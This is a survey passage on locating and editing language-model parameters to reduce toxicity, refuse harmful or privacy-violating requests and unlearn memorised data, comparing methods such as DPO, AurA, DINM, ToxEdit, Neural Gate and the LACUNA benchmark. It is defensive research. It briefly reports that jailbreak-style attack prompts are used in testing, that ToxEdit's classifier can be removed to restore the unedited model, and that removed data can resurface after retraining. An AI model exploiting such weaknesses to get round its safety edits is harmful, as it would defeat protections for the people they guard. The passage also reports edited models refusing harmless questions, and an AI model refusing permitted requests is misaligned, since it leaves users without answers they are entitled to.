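Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that consists of one vector, to predict whether a comment is toxic. The probe takes the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream, averaged over the comment's tokens. It was trained on a public set of 561,808 labelled comments and classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly.

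The group then kept the 128 neurons whose output vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the probe's vector. Using the unembedding matrix, they found that one neuron in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

To test these vectors, the group subtracted a multiple of one from the final residual stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme abuse. Subtracting the layer 19 neuron's output vector lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6. After the prompt "Holy", the model continued with "Cow" instead of a swear word.

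This test shows that the vector points towards abusive language, but not how much abuse the neuron itself causes, because the subtraction also applies where the neuron is inactive.

### The dispute over preference training

Developers usually reduce toxicity by further training instead of editing neurons. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. It minimises

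$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred text becomes more likely, and the rejected text less likely, than they were originally.

Lee and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, which lowered toxicity to 0.208. The toxic output vectors barely changed, but their neurons became less active on the test prompts. The group attributes this to many tiny weight changes in earlier layers, which shift the residual stream so it no longer activates the toxic neurons.

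They then took the seven neurons closest to the probe and multiplied their input vectors (the $k_i$ that determine activation) by 10. Toxicity returned to 0.458, so these neurons could still produce toxic output in the trained model. But amplifying them tenfold might make any model toxic, so the experiment doesn't prove that DPO worked by making them less active.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation directly on four models. They took each original model, set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO, and left everything else alone. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced, with the last two rows calculated from the group's toxicity scores:

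| Neurons changed | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a toxic word among their top 10 tokens | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| The 256 closest to the probe | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| All positively active toxic neurons that became less toxic | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| All neurons that became less toxic | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The explanation by Lee and colleagues therefore accounts for part of the effect in the model they studied and for much less in the newer ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across about half of all the feed-forward neurons. They sort these neurons into four groups:

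| Output vector | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

A negative activation reverses the effect of a neuron's output vector. A neuron with a toxic output vector and an activation of −0.20 therefore steers the model slightly away from abusive text, and a change to −0.21 slightly strengthens that effect. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports the same reversal in Qwen3 and argues that labelling a vector toxic or non-toxic is misleading without considering its activation.

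The choice of neurons partly explains the last row of the first table. Yang and colleagues chose neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen and left out those whose contribution had risen, so the changes should lower toxicity at least roughly as much as DPO did. The percentages also don't add up neatly. In Mistral-7B, changing 256 neurons had a larger effect than changing the roughly 70,000 in the third row. Still, the result shows that a handful of obviously toxic neurons can't explain what DPO does.

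The group also lowered toxicity without DPO by changing the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B this cut toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, the same level DPO reached. However, the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones less well, with the score falling from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

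### Damping neurons in proportion

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) also edits many neurons, but it selects those that respond to toxic text instead of those whose output vectors promote it. Its method, AurA, runs 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless sentences through the model and records each neuron's highest response to each sentence, before the non-linearity. It then calculates each neuron's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence produces a higher response than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the neuron's responses separate toxic from harmless sentences no better than chance, and a score of 1 means they separate them perfectly.

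Suppose that a neuron's highest responses are 5 and 3 on two toxic sentences, and 4 and 1 on two harmless ones. The toxic sentence has the higher response in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AurA multiplies the response of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

$$\alpha = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

This neuron keeps half of its response. One with an AUROC of 0.95 keeps a tenth, and one with 0.55 keeps nine-tenths. A developer can write the factors into the weights, so the edited model runs as fast as before. AurA applies them to the outputs of all linear layers outside attention, not only to the feed-forward neurons.

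The group compared AurA with zeroing the highest-scoring neurons. For zeroing, they tried different numbers of neurons on each model and reported the lowest toxicity that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 2. Each cell gives toxicity, then perplexity:

| Model | Unedited | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 / 29.07 | 0.348 / 28.90 | 0.289 / 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 9.00 | 0.346 / 8.99 | 0.180 / 9.52 |
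| Falcon-40B | 0.395 / 7.39 | 0.389 / 7.38 | 0.243 / 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 5.98 | 0.290 / 6.04 | 0.187 / 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 / 5.72 | 0.341 / 5.78 | 0.240 / 5.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 / 5.98 | 0.131 / 7.92 | 0.218 / 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 6.24 | 0.103 / 6.78 | 0.173 / 6.96 |

AurA did better on the five models in the upper rows, but zeroing did better on Llama-2 and Mistral. On Mistral, zeroing gave lower toxicity and perplexity than AurA, with almost the same accuracy on common-sense questions (56.9 per cent, against 57.2 for AurA). On Llama-2, zeroing reduced that accuracy by about 4 points, while AurA hardly changed it. Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral uses gated feed-forward layers, but they didn't test whether this explains the difference.

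AurA's practical advantage is that users don't have to choose how many neurons to edit. A wrong choice can severely damage the model. For example, zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised MPT-7B's perplexity above 1,000.

The choice of neurons matters too. When the group halved the responses of random sets of neurons in MPT-7B, perplexity rose and toxicity hardly changed. But a neuron that detects abuse does not necessarily produce it, and the model may also use that neuron to understand abusive messages. After AurA, the models became much worse at predicting toxic text, with a median rise in perplexity of 193. A content moderator who wanted to classify abuse with the edited model would need to check that it still could.

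AurA also roughly halved toxicity when an instruction-following version of Falcon-7B was prompted to be abusive. It failed on some prompts with instructions to be unethical and foolish, probably because the sentences used to score the neurons didn't cover those traits.

Later methods have reduced toxicity further. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.0 in Gemma-2-2B and 3.1 in Llama-3-8B. Linear-AcT, which shifts activations from values typical of toxic text towards those typical of harmless text, reduced it by factors of 7.5 and 4.3 in the same models. *SGM* (2025) uses AUROC scores to find and suppress toxic neurons in models that also process images.

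### Editing one layer with one example

Toxicity can also mean helping with a harmful request, such as explaining how to sell stolen art. The words of such an answer may be perfectly polite, so reading neurons through the vocabulary is little help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, search for a whole layer instead. Their method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), needs one harmful request, one safe answer and one unsafe answer. It runs both answers through the model and picks the layer where the resulting hidden states are furthest apart:

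$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

DINM then trains only that layer's feed-forward output matrix for 10 steps, using the loss

$$-0.1 \log P(\text{safe answer} \mid \text{harmful request}) + \text{KL}$$

The second term measures how much the edited model's predictions change on an ordinary question. DINM also ends every request with an instruction to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

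In Mistral-7B, the method chose the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test examples. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it chose layer 29 for 1,147 of them and layers 30 or 32 for the rest. The norm of the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so distances between hidden states tend to grow too. The formula may therefore favour late layers regardless of what the two answers contain.

To test edits, Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit, which combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts. An attack prompt wraps the question in a story or instruction meant to get round the model's safety training. After each edit, they test the model on the original question with its attack prompt, the question alone, the question with a different attack, a different question with the same attack, and a different question and attack. On the last four tests, the average share of safe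 responses rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3 to 96.8 per cent for Mistral-7B.

Edited models also sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city is home to the International Criminal Court. Mistral's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 51.2 to 47.5 per cent.

The control experiments on Mistral-7B show where the improvement came from. These averages include all five tests:

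| Treatment | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 46.1% |
| Added sentence, no editing | 71.6% |
| Added sentence, layer 1 edited | 67.9% |
| Added sentence, layer 15 edited | 76.7% |
| Added sentence, layer 31 edited | 77.6% |
| Added sentence, layer 32 edited (DINM) | 96.6% |
| Layer 32 edited, no added sentence | 80.3% |

The added sentence alone achieved about half of DINM's improvement. Editing layer 15 or 31 added only 5 or 6 points to that, and editing layer 1 made the result slightly worse. The choice of layer affects how well the edit works, but this doesn't prove that the chosen layer stores the harmful content. Layer 32 is also the last one before the unembedding matrix, so training it is the most direct way to make the opening words of a refusal more likely.

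Wang and colleagues argue that DINM erases toxic parameters, while DPO only steers activity away from them. They report that a toxicity probe's score for the edited matrix fell by 2.72 per cent and that the activations entering the matrix did not change. Both findings are weak evidence for the claim, because the probe's score is still more than 97 per cent of its original value, and editing the output matrix can't change the activations that enter it on the same text. *DSCD* (2025), which describes a method that works during decoding, reports that using only the "toxic layer" raised the success rate on SafeEdit by just 4.19 points, to 61.71 per cent.

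### Sending harmful requests to an edited copy

In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that DINM had a much worse effect on harmless requests. They compared a model's answers to harmless instructions before and after editing, on a scale where 100 means the meaning did not change. After DINM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 3.9 and Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 13.6. General knowledge scores fell by less than 2 points in both models, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the problem.

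Their own method, ToxEdit, keeps the original output matrix $W$ of one layer and trains a copy, $W^*$, to produce refusals. A classifier examines the hidden state at the last token of the request and decides which matrix to use:

$$\text{ff}(x) = \begin{cases} W a & \text{if the request looks safe} \\ W^* a & \text{if it looks harmful} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the vector of the layer's activations. The classifier is a support vector machine, which separates the two kinds of request with a flat boundary. Lu and colleagues trained one for each layer on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and made the edit at the layer whose classifier worked best.

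A harmless request that the classifier recognises goes through exactly the same weights as before, so the edit can't affect the answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the results were:

| Method | Safe responses to new attacks and questions | Similarity of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DINM | 99.4% | 3.9 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6% | 95.4 |
| ToxEdit's edited matrix used for every request | 99.3% | 6.7 |

The last row shows that the classifier provides nearly all the protection for harmless answers. Without it, the edited matrix is about as damaging as DINM.

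The same design leaves the original matrix in the model, so anyone who has the weights can delete the classifier and get back the unedited model. Someone who can only send requests has to get past the classifier. Leaving attack prompts out of the training data lowered the share of safe responses to new questions with new attacks from 98.7 to 74.4 per cent. ToxEdit is therefore closer to an input filter than to an edit that removes content, and it suits a company that runs the model on its own servers.

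### Repetition, repeated edits and other languages

An answer may pass a safety classifier because it is meaningless. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that some edited models answered harmful requests with text such as "Car. Car. Car." They call this pseudo-detoxification. To detect it, they count an answer as a failure if it is unsafe or extremely repetitive.

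DINM and a more ordinary fine-tuning edit, FT-M, were tested on six models. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and 10 training steps, DINM removed most unsafe answers to 50 requests, but Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost only repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

This is a harsh test for Mistral-7B, because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times lower. But even at lower rates, unsafe answers fell only gradually and never came close to zero, while repetition rose. In a milder example from the original paper, the edited Mistral responds to the question about stolen art by repeating that selling such items is against the law. The near-total change in Llama-3's harmless answers after DINM probably has the same cause, since its score for varied wording fell from 7.89 to 1.20.

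Dong and colleagues next applied 10 edits in a row to each model, using settings chosen to minimise failures, and retested all 10 requests after every edit. The edits worked together only in Llama-2-7B, where failures fell steadily. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became repetitive, Ministral-8B gave more unsafe answers, and Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit. The group tried only one order, and order made a large difference to OVE, so another order might have worked better, but a company can't rely on finding one that does.

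The third test used 100 requests in nine languages. DINM worked consistently only on Qwen2-7B, where edits made in English also protected against requests in Chinese. On the other models its effect was much weaker, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and few English edits carried over to other languages. The counts for Qwen2-7B show how much depends on the method:

| Language of the edit and the test | Unsafe before editing | After DINM | After FT-M |
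|---|---|---|---|
| English, tested in English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Chinese, tested in Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| English, tested in Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

Human annotators agreed with the safety classifier on at least 95 per cent of these answers, so the edit did work on Qwen2-7B. But that result is weak evidence of how the same edit will affect another model.

### Declining questions about private images

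Editing can also train a model to refuse private questions whose answers it never memorised. For example, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can read a passport number from a photograph, and removing training data from its weights wouldn't prevent this. In *Neural Gate*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edit such models to refuse these requests.

One method uses pairs of questions that differ only in the detail requested, such as the type of a passport and its number. For each pair, it learns a vector $m$, with entries between −1 and 1, that multiplies the model's representation of the word "passport" in one layer. Training adjusts $m$ so that the model refuses the private question and still answers the harmless one, while changing as few entries as possible. A negative entry means refusal required reversing the sign of that coordinate.

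Most of the coordinates that changed sign did so in fewer than 30 per cent of the pairs, which suggests that they depended on the particular image or question. Neural Gate keeps only those that changed sign in more than 30 per cent of the pairs, fewer than a tenth of the total. It then trains the layer's feed-forward weights on both kinds of question. At the subject word, it lets the gradient pass only through the coordinates it kept, while gradients from other words are unrestricted. Cao and colleagues call the coordinates neurons, but they are part of the layer's output, not hidden units of the feed-forward layer.

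The first score below averages the refusal rate on private questions and the answer rate on harmless ones. The second is the refusal rate on MLLMGuard, a separate set of privacy attacks:

| Model | Method | Paired questions | MLLMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Unedited | 55.6% | 40.4% |
| | DINM | 93.1% | 75.2% |
| | Neural Gate | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| | Neural Gate without the restriction | 90.1% | 61.5% |
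| LLaVA-1.5 | Unedited | 51.1% | 36.7% |
| | DINM | 94.0% | 69.7% |
| | Neural Gate | 96.1% | 75.2% |
| | Neural Gate without the restriction | 95.5% | 71.6% |

Restricting the coordinates helped MiniGPT-4 considerably on unfamiliar attacks but made little difference to LLaVA. On three general vision tests, LLaVA's average accuracy stayed at 72.3 per cent and MiniGPT-4's rose from 54.2 to 63.3 per cent. The comparison with the unrestricted version doesn't show whether the benefit came from choosing these particular coordinates or from changing fewer of them. Separating the two would require a comparison with a random set of coordinates of the same size.

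Cao and colleagues also tried a simple filter that rejected any question containing private keywords from the training data. It rejected only 17.4 per cent of the MLLMGuard questions, so the edited models had learned more than a list of words. Their refusals were still inconsistent. One edited model refused questions about trade secrets, which the training pairs didn't cover, but answered a sensitive question about drones.

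## Testing whether the located parameters hold the content

An edit can stop a leak even if the edited parameters don't store the leaked content. In the toy model that leaked Anna's phone number, neuron 2 caused the leak, while neuron 1 raised the scores of "7" and "4" equally. Suppose a developer edits the wrong neuron, changing neuron 1's output vector from (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) to (−3.5, 0.5, −0.5). The probability of "7" falls from 90 to 14 per cent, the same result as editing neuron 2's output vector. The edit doesn't affect the train prompt, because neuron 1 is inactive there. It therefore does better on the usual tests than the edit to neuron 2. But neuron 2 still favours "7" as strongly as before, so the leak returns if later training weakens neuron 1.

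Researchers often check a localisation by editing the chosen place and seeing whether the output changes, as Dai and colleagues did with knowledge neurons. The toy example shows why this check is weak and needs at least a comparison with edits made elsewhere.

### Causal tracing and the success of edits

MEMIT edits layers chosen by causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well an edit works there.

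Tracing starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", where "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and sees how much of the probability returns. The tracing effect is

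$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the copied outputs bring the probability of "Seattle" back up to 0.462, the effect is 0.5, and those layers carry about half of what the model needs to give the answer.

The group took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME, a single-layer relative of MEMIT, to replace each with a false one, such as placing a Madrid university in Sweden. They made each edit at nine layers, one layer at a time. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability after an edit, as a share of the largest possible rise.

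The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits worked.

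These numbers partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7 per cent. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits work at so many layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have contributed.

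Erasing facts, where the edit only had to make the right answer less likely, gave a similar result. The tracing effect and the layer together explained at most about 1.5 per cent more of the variation in edit success than the layer alone. The experiments used short factual prompts and whole layers, so they don't directly test a search for the neurons behind a memorised passage.

### Giving random locations the best possible edit

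A comparison with random locations can also mislead if the edit suits the chosen locations better than the random ones. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a clear example in Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads. They repeated an earlier experiment on making the model more truthful. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head. The vector points from the average activity on false answers to the average on true ones.

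With this edit, the chosen heads did far better than 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). However, the random heads may have received worse edits, so this may be weaker evidence that the chosen heads matter for truthfulness than most researchers would assume. The probes and the vectors come from the same activity, so where a head's probe is poor, its vector is probably mostly noise.

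Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. If $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and $W_h$ maps head $h$ to the residual stream, the edit changes the stream from $r$ to

$$r + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $S$ is the set of heads under test. Training adjusts $a$, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and the vectors $b_h$, which set its direction. The training objective, like DPO, makes true answers more likely relative to false ones.

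The trained edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but so did trained edits at many of the random sets, including sets that had looked useless in the first comparison. The pair then tried editing 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. For 5 of them, none of which had an accurate probe, editing that head alone matched training all the heads. The chosen heads still did slightly better, but only on multiple-choice questions.

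The experiment covered truthfulness, which is a broad tendency, and attention heads rather than feed-forward neurons. A phone number may be harder to insert at a random place than a tendency to tell the truth. But suppressing a phone number should be easy, because the edit only has to make the model get one digit wrong.

The result also weakens the random control for OVE. Because OVE scales each edit to what the neuron already contributes to the target token, most of the random neurons probably received almost no edit. The control therefore doesn't show that a well-designed edit to five other neurons would have failed.

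### Planting a text in known neurons

A direct test needs a model in which the researcher knows where the content is. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created such models by training a new text into neurons they chose. They call this test INJ, for injection.

They used 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. For each definition they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1 per cent of its feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only the output vectors of those neurons until the model knew the definition almost perfectly. A localisation method then had to find the neurons. Chang and colleagues compared five:

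- **Zero-Out** sets one neuron at a time to zero and measures how much worse the model predicts the text.
- **Integrated gradients** is the score that DEPN uses.
- **Activations** multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector.
- **Slimming** learns a mask that keeps the model reciting the text while shrinking as many mask values as possible.
- **Hard Concrete** does the same with mask values that are nearly all 0 or 1, using the distribution that Chen and colleagues later used for their privacy mask.

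Unlike a privacy mask, the last two look for a small set of neurons that is enough to recite the text.

The table shows recall, the share of the trained neurons that each method found when it could select 1 per cent of the neurons in each layer. Each method selects as many neurons as the group trained, so recall is also the share of its selected neurons that had been trained.

| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
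|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Slimming | 48.1% | 19.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Zero-Out | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Activations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Every method beat chance, but in the largest model, about seven in eight of the neurons that integrated gradients picked did not store the text. Some of these neurons probably still helped produce it by handling grammar or common words.

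The methods did better when the group trained each definition into only 0.1 per cent of the neurons and let each method select the same number. In Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete then found 46.4 per cent of those neurons and integrated gradients found 29.3 per cent. Selecting more neurons also raises recall. When the group trained the original 1 per cent and let the methods select 5 per cent, Hard Concrete found 76.4 per cent of the trained neurons, but about 85 per cent of its selections were wrong.

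### Deleting text the model memorised by itself

Because ordinary training doesn't confine a text to neurons picked beforehand, Chang and colleagues ran a second test, DEL (for deletion), on passages the models had memorised in pretraining. They used 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT2-XL. They zeroed the neurons a method had selected for one passage and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in all the others. They left the lowest layer alone because zeroing neurons there damages the model's recall of every passage.

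They argue that zeroing a neuron is better evidence of localisation than a trained edit, because zeroing can only remove the neuron's contribution. A trained edit can add a new contribution that overrides the content, as in the experiments on truthfulness.

These results are for Pythia 2.8B when each method could zero 0.5 per cent of the neurons in each layer. The model received the correct preceding tokens at each step, and its accuracy started close to 100 per cent.

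| Method | Fall in accuracy, target passage | Fall in accuracy, other passages | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 53.2 points | 10.5 points | 0.56 |
| Slimming | 45.1 points | 7.0 points | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3 points | 2.1 points | 0.18 |
| Zero-Out | 25.9 points | 2.5 points | 0.35 |
| Activations | 25.5 points | 6.1 points | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.02 |

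Hard Concrete and Slimming did best in both tests, followed by Zero-Out and integrated gradients, with Activations usually last. Reassuringly, the methods ranked in much the same order on planted text as on natural memorisation. The two mask methods probably do better because, unlike Zero-Out, they choose neurons as a group and so account for neurons that can substitute for one another.

Hard Concrete deletes more of the target passage per neuron zeroed, but it isn't clearly more selective. Zeroing 0.1 per cent of the neurons with Hard Concrete took 29.0 points from the target and 3.7 from the other passages. With integrated gradients, zeroing 0.5 per cent took 30.3 points from the target but only 2.1 from the others.

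No method found neurons that served only one passage. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete located for one passage lowered accuracy on the other passages by an average of 14.7 points, or about 7 of the 48 tokens tested. The damage was uneven. In GPT2-XL, deleting one mailing address also damaged other mailing addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another.

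One possible explanation is that the method fails to separate neurons that belong to different addresses. Another is that the model uses the same neurons for many addresses. INJ can't be used to tell which is correct because each of its models learned only one new text. If the neurons are shared, a better search won't help remove one address while keeping the rest.

The deletion test also gives some evidence that memorised text is spread over layers. In GPT2-XL, the group zeroed roughly 300 neurons in a single layer, chosen by integrated gradients, instead of zeroing the same number across the model. This was less effective in every layer except one near the bottom, where it also badly damaged the other passages.

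### LACUNA: private data in a known set of weights

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, extends the planting approach to many people at once and to methods that change weights. The group further trained two open models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with 7 billion, on records of 1,200 invented people, questions and answers about them, and ordinary text.

They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, with no overlap. The eligible weights were all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. With 1 or 2 per cent of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise the records well enough to use.

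Three of the groups are people to forget, and the other three are people to keep. The private data to forget therefore lies in a known 15 per cent of the eligible weights, called the forget mask. The test is whether a removal method changes those weights more than the rest.

The score is an AUC, the statistic AurA also uses to compare neurons. It is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the mask changed more than a randomly chosen weight outside it. If two weights inside the mask changed by 0.9 and 0.3, and three outside it changed by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changes weights without regard to the mask scores about 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also tried scores that measure whether a weight moved back towards the value it had before the private training. For each method, they report whichever score is most favourable.

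They tested three existing methods, AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that restricts its updates to directions that should not affect preserved facts. MemFlex selects modules by comparing gradients. SimNPO can train all the weights to make the private answers less likely, pushing less hard as those answers become unlikely. For comparison, they also built OracleGrad, which receives the forget mask and trains only the weights inside it. It uses plain gradient ascent on the data to forget and ordinary training on the data to keep.

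For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | Tokens to forget, still predicted correctly | Tokens to keep, still predicted correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

SimNPO suppressed most of the addresses but changed weights almost regardless of where the addresses were stored. It also lowered accuracy on a set of easy science questions by 18 percentage points. In the larger model, its AUC for email addresses was 0.512, and it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 28.8 points. MemFlex's 98 per cent is less reassuring because the complete answers it was meant to keep had an average probability of only 1.7 per cent.

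### Bringing the addresses back

The group then tested whether the removed data would resurface. They briefly trained each edited model on questions about other invented people, whose details it had memorised but nobody had tried to remove. This training updated only the last two blocks and included nothing about the people to be forgotten. They then asked the model for each of 100 forgotten details up to 200 times and counted a leak if the right answer appeared even once.

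Many email addresses leaked again after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise edits erase content while imprecise ones only hide it.

The results for numerical data don't fit this explanation. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, although its AUC was still about 0.515. The 7-billion-parameter model leaked no phone numbers after editing with MemFlex, whose AUC was 0.500. An imprecise edit can therefore withstand this attack. The larger model also leaked less overall, and the group doesn't know whether it is more secure or the attack is too weak for it.

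Even for email addresses, OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it may change, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. One could separate them by running OracleGrad's objective once on the forget mask, once on a random 15 per cent of the weights, and once on all the weights.

### How far LACUNA applies to neuron editing

LACUNA scatters each group's data across individual weights. In an average neuron, about 15 per cent of the weights in the output vector belong to the forget mask. Zeroing the neuron changes every weight in that vector, so a method that does this would score close to 0.5 whichever neuron it chose. The masks also cover about the same share of every eligible layer, so a method can't raise its score by targeting particular layers.

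This makes the result for AlphaEdit hard to interpret. Like MEMIT, it builds its update from a few vectors, each of which affects a whole row or column of a matrix, so the update can't target only randomly scattered weights. MemFlex chooses among modules that all contain similar shares of the mask. Boglioni and colleagues also calculated precision within only the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit, and the scores did not improve. SimNPO had the fairest test, because gradient training can change each weight by a different amount. Its score of 0.515 is therefore the best evidence in LACUNA that training a model to suppress an answer doesn't automatically change the weights where the answer was learned.

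The group also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads. The models memorised the data about as well with these as with masks of scattered weights, but the group chose the scattered design because it works with any architecture. Masks made of whole neurons would be more useful for testing methods such as DEPN, JEPA-PRUNE and NeuMuter, which the group did not run.

They would need a different score as well. Suppose that the forget mask contains 15 per cent of the neurons, and a method zeroes 0.5 per cent of all neurons, every one of them inside the mask. It has made no mistakes, but it has changed only one in thirty of the neurons in the mask. If ties count as half, its AUC is

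$$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{30} \approx 0.517$$

which is hardly better than SimNPO's. Precision (the share of edited neurons that lie inside the mask) would show that the choice was perfect, and recall would show how much the method had missed.

The removal task is easier than most real requests. In early experiments, some methods performed poorly when the details to forget and the details to keep were of the same type, so the final tests always use different types. A method might have to forget one group's email addresses and keep another group's driver's licence numbers, but it never has to forget one person's email address and keep another's. DEL suggests that shared neurons cause the most trouble when the details are of the same type.

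OracleGrad's success also depends on how the group trained the models. The weights it edited held private data about the people to forget and none about the people to keep, so it could overwrite them fairly freely. An ordinary model may have no such set of weights for even a perfect search to find. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training.

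### Whether better localisation makes removal last

Researchers disagree about whether locating content helps to remove it. According to Boglioni and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that successful unlearning doesn't depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. This would extend Hase and colleagues' conclusion from editing to unlearning.

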